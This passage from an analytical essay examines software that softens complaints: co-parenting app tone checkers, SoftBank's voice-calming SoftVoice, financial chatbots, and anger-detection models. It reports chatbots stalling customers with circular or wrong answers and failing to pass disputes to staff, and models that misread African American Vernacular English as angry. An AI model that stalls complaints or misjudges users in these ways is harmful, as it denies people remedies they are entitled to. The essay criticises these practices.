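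Irving's survey had a small sample and covered co-parenting apps in general, not just tone checkers. It included only mothers who were still using an app, which leaves out those who gave up because it made things worse. The mothers in the harmed group had separated 6.9 years earlier on average, compared with 3 years in the other group. Irving suggests the harmed group may have faced more entrenched coercive control, meaning a sustained pattern of behaviour that takes away another person's freedom. Irving and Boxall later interviewed 18 separated mothers for *Post-separation Parenting Apps as Tools for Control and Resistance* (2026), and found that record-keeping was central to both the abuse and the mothers' resistance to it.

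Professionals often recommend the apps, and some Australian judges have ordered parents to use them. Family Mediation Council's *Our Family Wizard, an Invaluable Aid to Encourage Co-Parenting* (2022), a blog post by a British family mediator, credits ToneMeter with calming high-conflict cases. In *Popular post-separation parenting smartphone apps*, by Smyth, Payne and colleagues (2023), 30 mediators became less enthusiastic about such apps after role-playing hostile former couples on nine of them. The ratings for all nine fell between poor and fair, though they mainly concerned ease of use. Smyth and colleagues add that nobody has yet shown the apps to be safe or effective in everyday life, which is a good reason for a judge to hesitate before ordering a frightened parent to use one.

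### Making angry callers sound calm

The telecoms company SoftBank launched SoftVoice in Japan in February 2026 and sells it to other companies. The software makes angry customers sound calmer to call-centre staff by altering features of their voices during the call, such as pitch and intensity, without changing their words. SoftBank (2026) reports that in development tests, the software reduced an index of how angry callers sounded by more than 30%, with no measurable harm to call quality or to the time staff took. Asia News Network's *Japan's SoftBank launches AI service for call centres* (2026) describes the 30% as a fall in employees' mental burden, but SoftBank only infers from the tests that the software can reduce stress.

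Staff have a strong claim to protection from abuse, and Japan has decided to make companies shield them from "customer harassment" starting in October 2026. Archer and Mills's objection to calming applies only partly to SoftVoice, because the software changes what the listener hears without asking the caller to do anything. But the caller's anger doesn't get what Frye calls uptake, because the employee never receives it as anger, and the caller may not know this.

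Hiding the anger could also change what the caller gets. The bank experiments by Glikson and colleagues suggest that making every caller sound milder might help customers in some call centres and cost them money in others. SoftBank reports no figures on refunds or solved problems. Alarm can also make a voice loud and high, and a tenant who shouts because she can smell gas needs the employee to hear it.

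Besides changing voices, SoftVoice can play automated warnings, in three stages, to callers who use abusive language or stay on the line too long. Call length is a poor sign of abuse, because a customer whose problem is still unsolved after three earlier calls has more to explain. SoftBank (2024) defines customer harassment to include excessive or unreasonable demands as well as verbal abuse. An employee could easily consider a large but justified claim excessive. A SoftBank official told reporters that it is often hard to draw a clear line between harassment and legitimate complaints, and concluded that it is effective to remove only the upsetting element and leave the content alone. This is a sensible argument for changing the voice, but it is also an argument against the automated warnings, because they depend on telling harassment from legitimate complaints.

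### Company chatbots that keep complaints from people

A company chatbot can weaken a complaint by keeping it from anyone who could act on it, even if the wording is unchanged. The CFPB reports complaints about financial companies' chatbots that gave basic, circular answers, sent customers to FAQs, or got the facts wrong. The agency's longer report, *Chatbots in Consumer Finance* (2023), also warned that customers could be left unable to reach a human, and that a chatbot might not recognise when a customer was raising a dispute.

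A customer who has been charged twice may get a fourth polite answer about how fees work. Goffman called this stalling. The customer has nobody to be angry with and no refusal to appeal. If they think the chatbot is merely confused, they may keep rewording the question instead of complaining to a regulator.

The agency's findings cannot show how often this happens, because customers whose chatbot solved the problem had no reason to complain about it. A chatbot that refunds a double charge at midnight is much better than a telephone queue. The CFPB says financial companies have legal obligations to respond to disputes and may breach them by giving customers inaccurate information. Companies could guard against losing complaints by adopting the English housing code's definition of a complaint. A chatbot would then log any expression of dissatisfaction as a complaint, give the customer a reference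 number and pass the complaint to staff.

### Errors in deciding who is angry

Software that softens only angry messages must first recognise anger, and it makes more mistakes with some people than with others. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested emotion-recognition models on tweets from Los Angeles. People labelled the emotions in 875 of the tweets. About half of these had many features of African American Vernacular English, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary, and only African American speakers of that variety labelled them.

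Among tweets that the labellers did not consider angry, SpanEmo, a popular model, found anger in 25% of those in General American English and 60% of those in African American Vernacular English. GPT-4o-mini made fewer such errors overall, but its error rate was 2.8 times as high for tweets in African American Vernacular English. It also missed joy in them four times as often. Swear words seem to explain part of the gap, because they influenced the models more than they influenced speakers of the dialect.

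The exact percentages are less certain than the pattern. The tweets date from 2010 to 2014, and only three people labelled the African American ones. The researchers also counted SpanEmo as detecting an emotion whenever its score reached 0.05, a low threshold that probably produced many false alarms in both groups. But the gap can't be due to the three African American labellers overlooking anger, because they saw more of it in the tweets than the other labellers did.

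On a dispute platform with this kind of error, the software would flag a Black tenant's calm message as angry and suggest a rewrite. If he accepted it, his message would needlessly lose some of its meaning. On a phone line using similar software, he might get a warning.

Moderation software can also flag an account of a wrong as if it were an attack. *People Who Share Encounters with Racism Are Silenced Online by Humans and Machines* (Lee et al., 2024) examined posts from a neighbourhood social media platform and found that both human users and five widely used moderation systems disproportionately flagged those in which people described their own experiences of racism. In a follow-up experiment, Black Americans who saw someone else's post about racism flagged thought worse of the community and their place in it. Rewording the platform's guidelines made people less likely to flag such posts,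 which suggests some of the human error was easy to correct.

These mistakes matter more in complaints than in ordinary conversation, because complainants often have to repeat something offensive. An employee who reports a racist insult needs to say what the insult was. LLMediator's search for inflammatory terms would not distinguish between a tenant who swears at the agent and one who quotes what the agent called him. A rewrite that removed the offensive word from the second tenant's message would also remove the evidence of what the agent said.

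### Choice, balance, records and demands

| System | Who chose the softening | Whether both sides face it | Whether the original is kept | Whether the demand survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMediator | The platform offers it, the sender accepts or refuses | Yes | The sender can send it instead | Weakened in the leak example |
| OurFamilyWizard | The sender, though a court may order the use of an app | Yes, if both subscriptions include it | Only the final message | The company says so, without test results |
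| SoftVoice | The company that receives the call | No, only callers | SoftVoice records calls, but SoftBank does not specify which voice | The words do, the effect on remedies is unknown |
| Financial companies' chatbots | The company | No, only customers | Depends on the company | Not if the chatbot fails to recognise it |
| Argyle and colleagues' chat tool | The researchers offered it, the sender accepted or refused | No, one person in each pair | The sender could send it instead | Nobody had a demand, but opinions survived |

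The systems that leave the decision to the sender are clearly better than those that do not. But this choice gives less protection than it appears to when the sender is tired and can accept the rewrite with one tap, or when a judge has ordered both parents to use the app.

Applying the same filter to both sides can also be unfair. The agent's request that the tenant be patient contains no angry words, so it would pass any tone checker, while the tenant's reply about 19 days without heating might not. A rule against angry language therefore restricts the person with the grievance more than the person who caused it. A platform could reduce this imbalance by also flagging replies that ignore a question or give no date, since the side that wants to delay often sends these.

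Keeping the original message is simplest for phone calls. A company that softens callers' voices for its staff can store the unaltered recording, so that a manager or ombudsman can later hear how urgent the call was. But people would stop using a tone checker for written messages if their former partner's lawyer could obtain the drafts they decided not to send.

The demand is the easiest part of a message to protect, but none of these systems appears to protect it separately. A dispute platform could ask the tenant to enter the remedy and the deadline in separate boxes that the rewriting tool could not edit, and show them to the agent above the message. The agent would then still see "Repair the heating by 27 November" at the top, however friendly GPT-4 made the rest.
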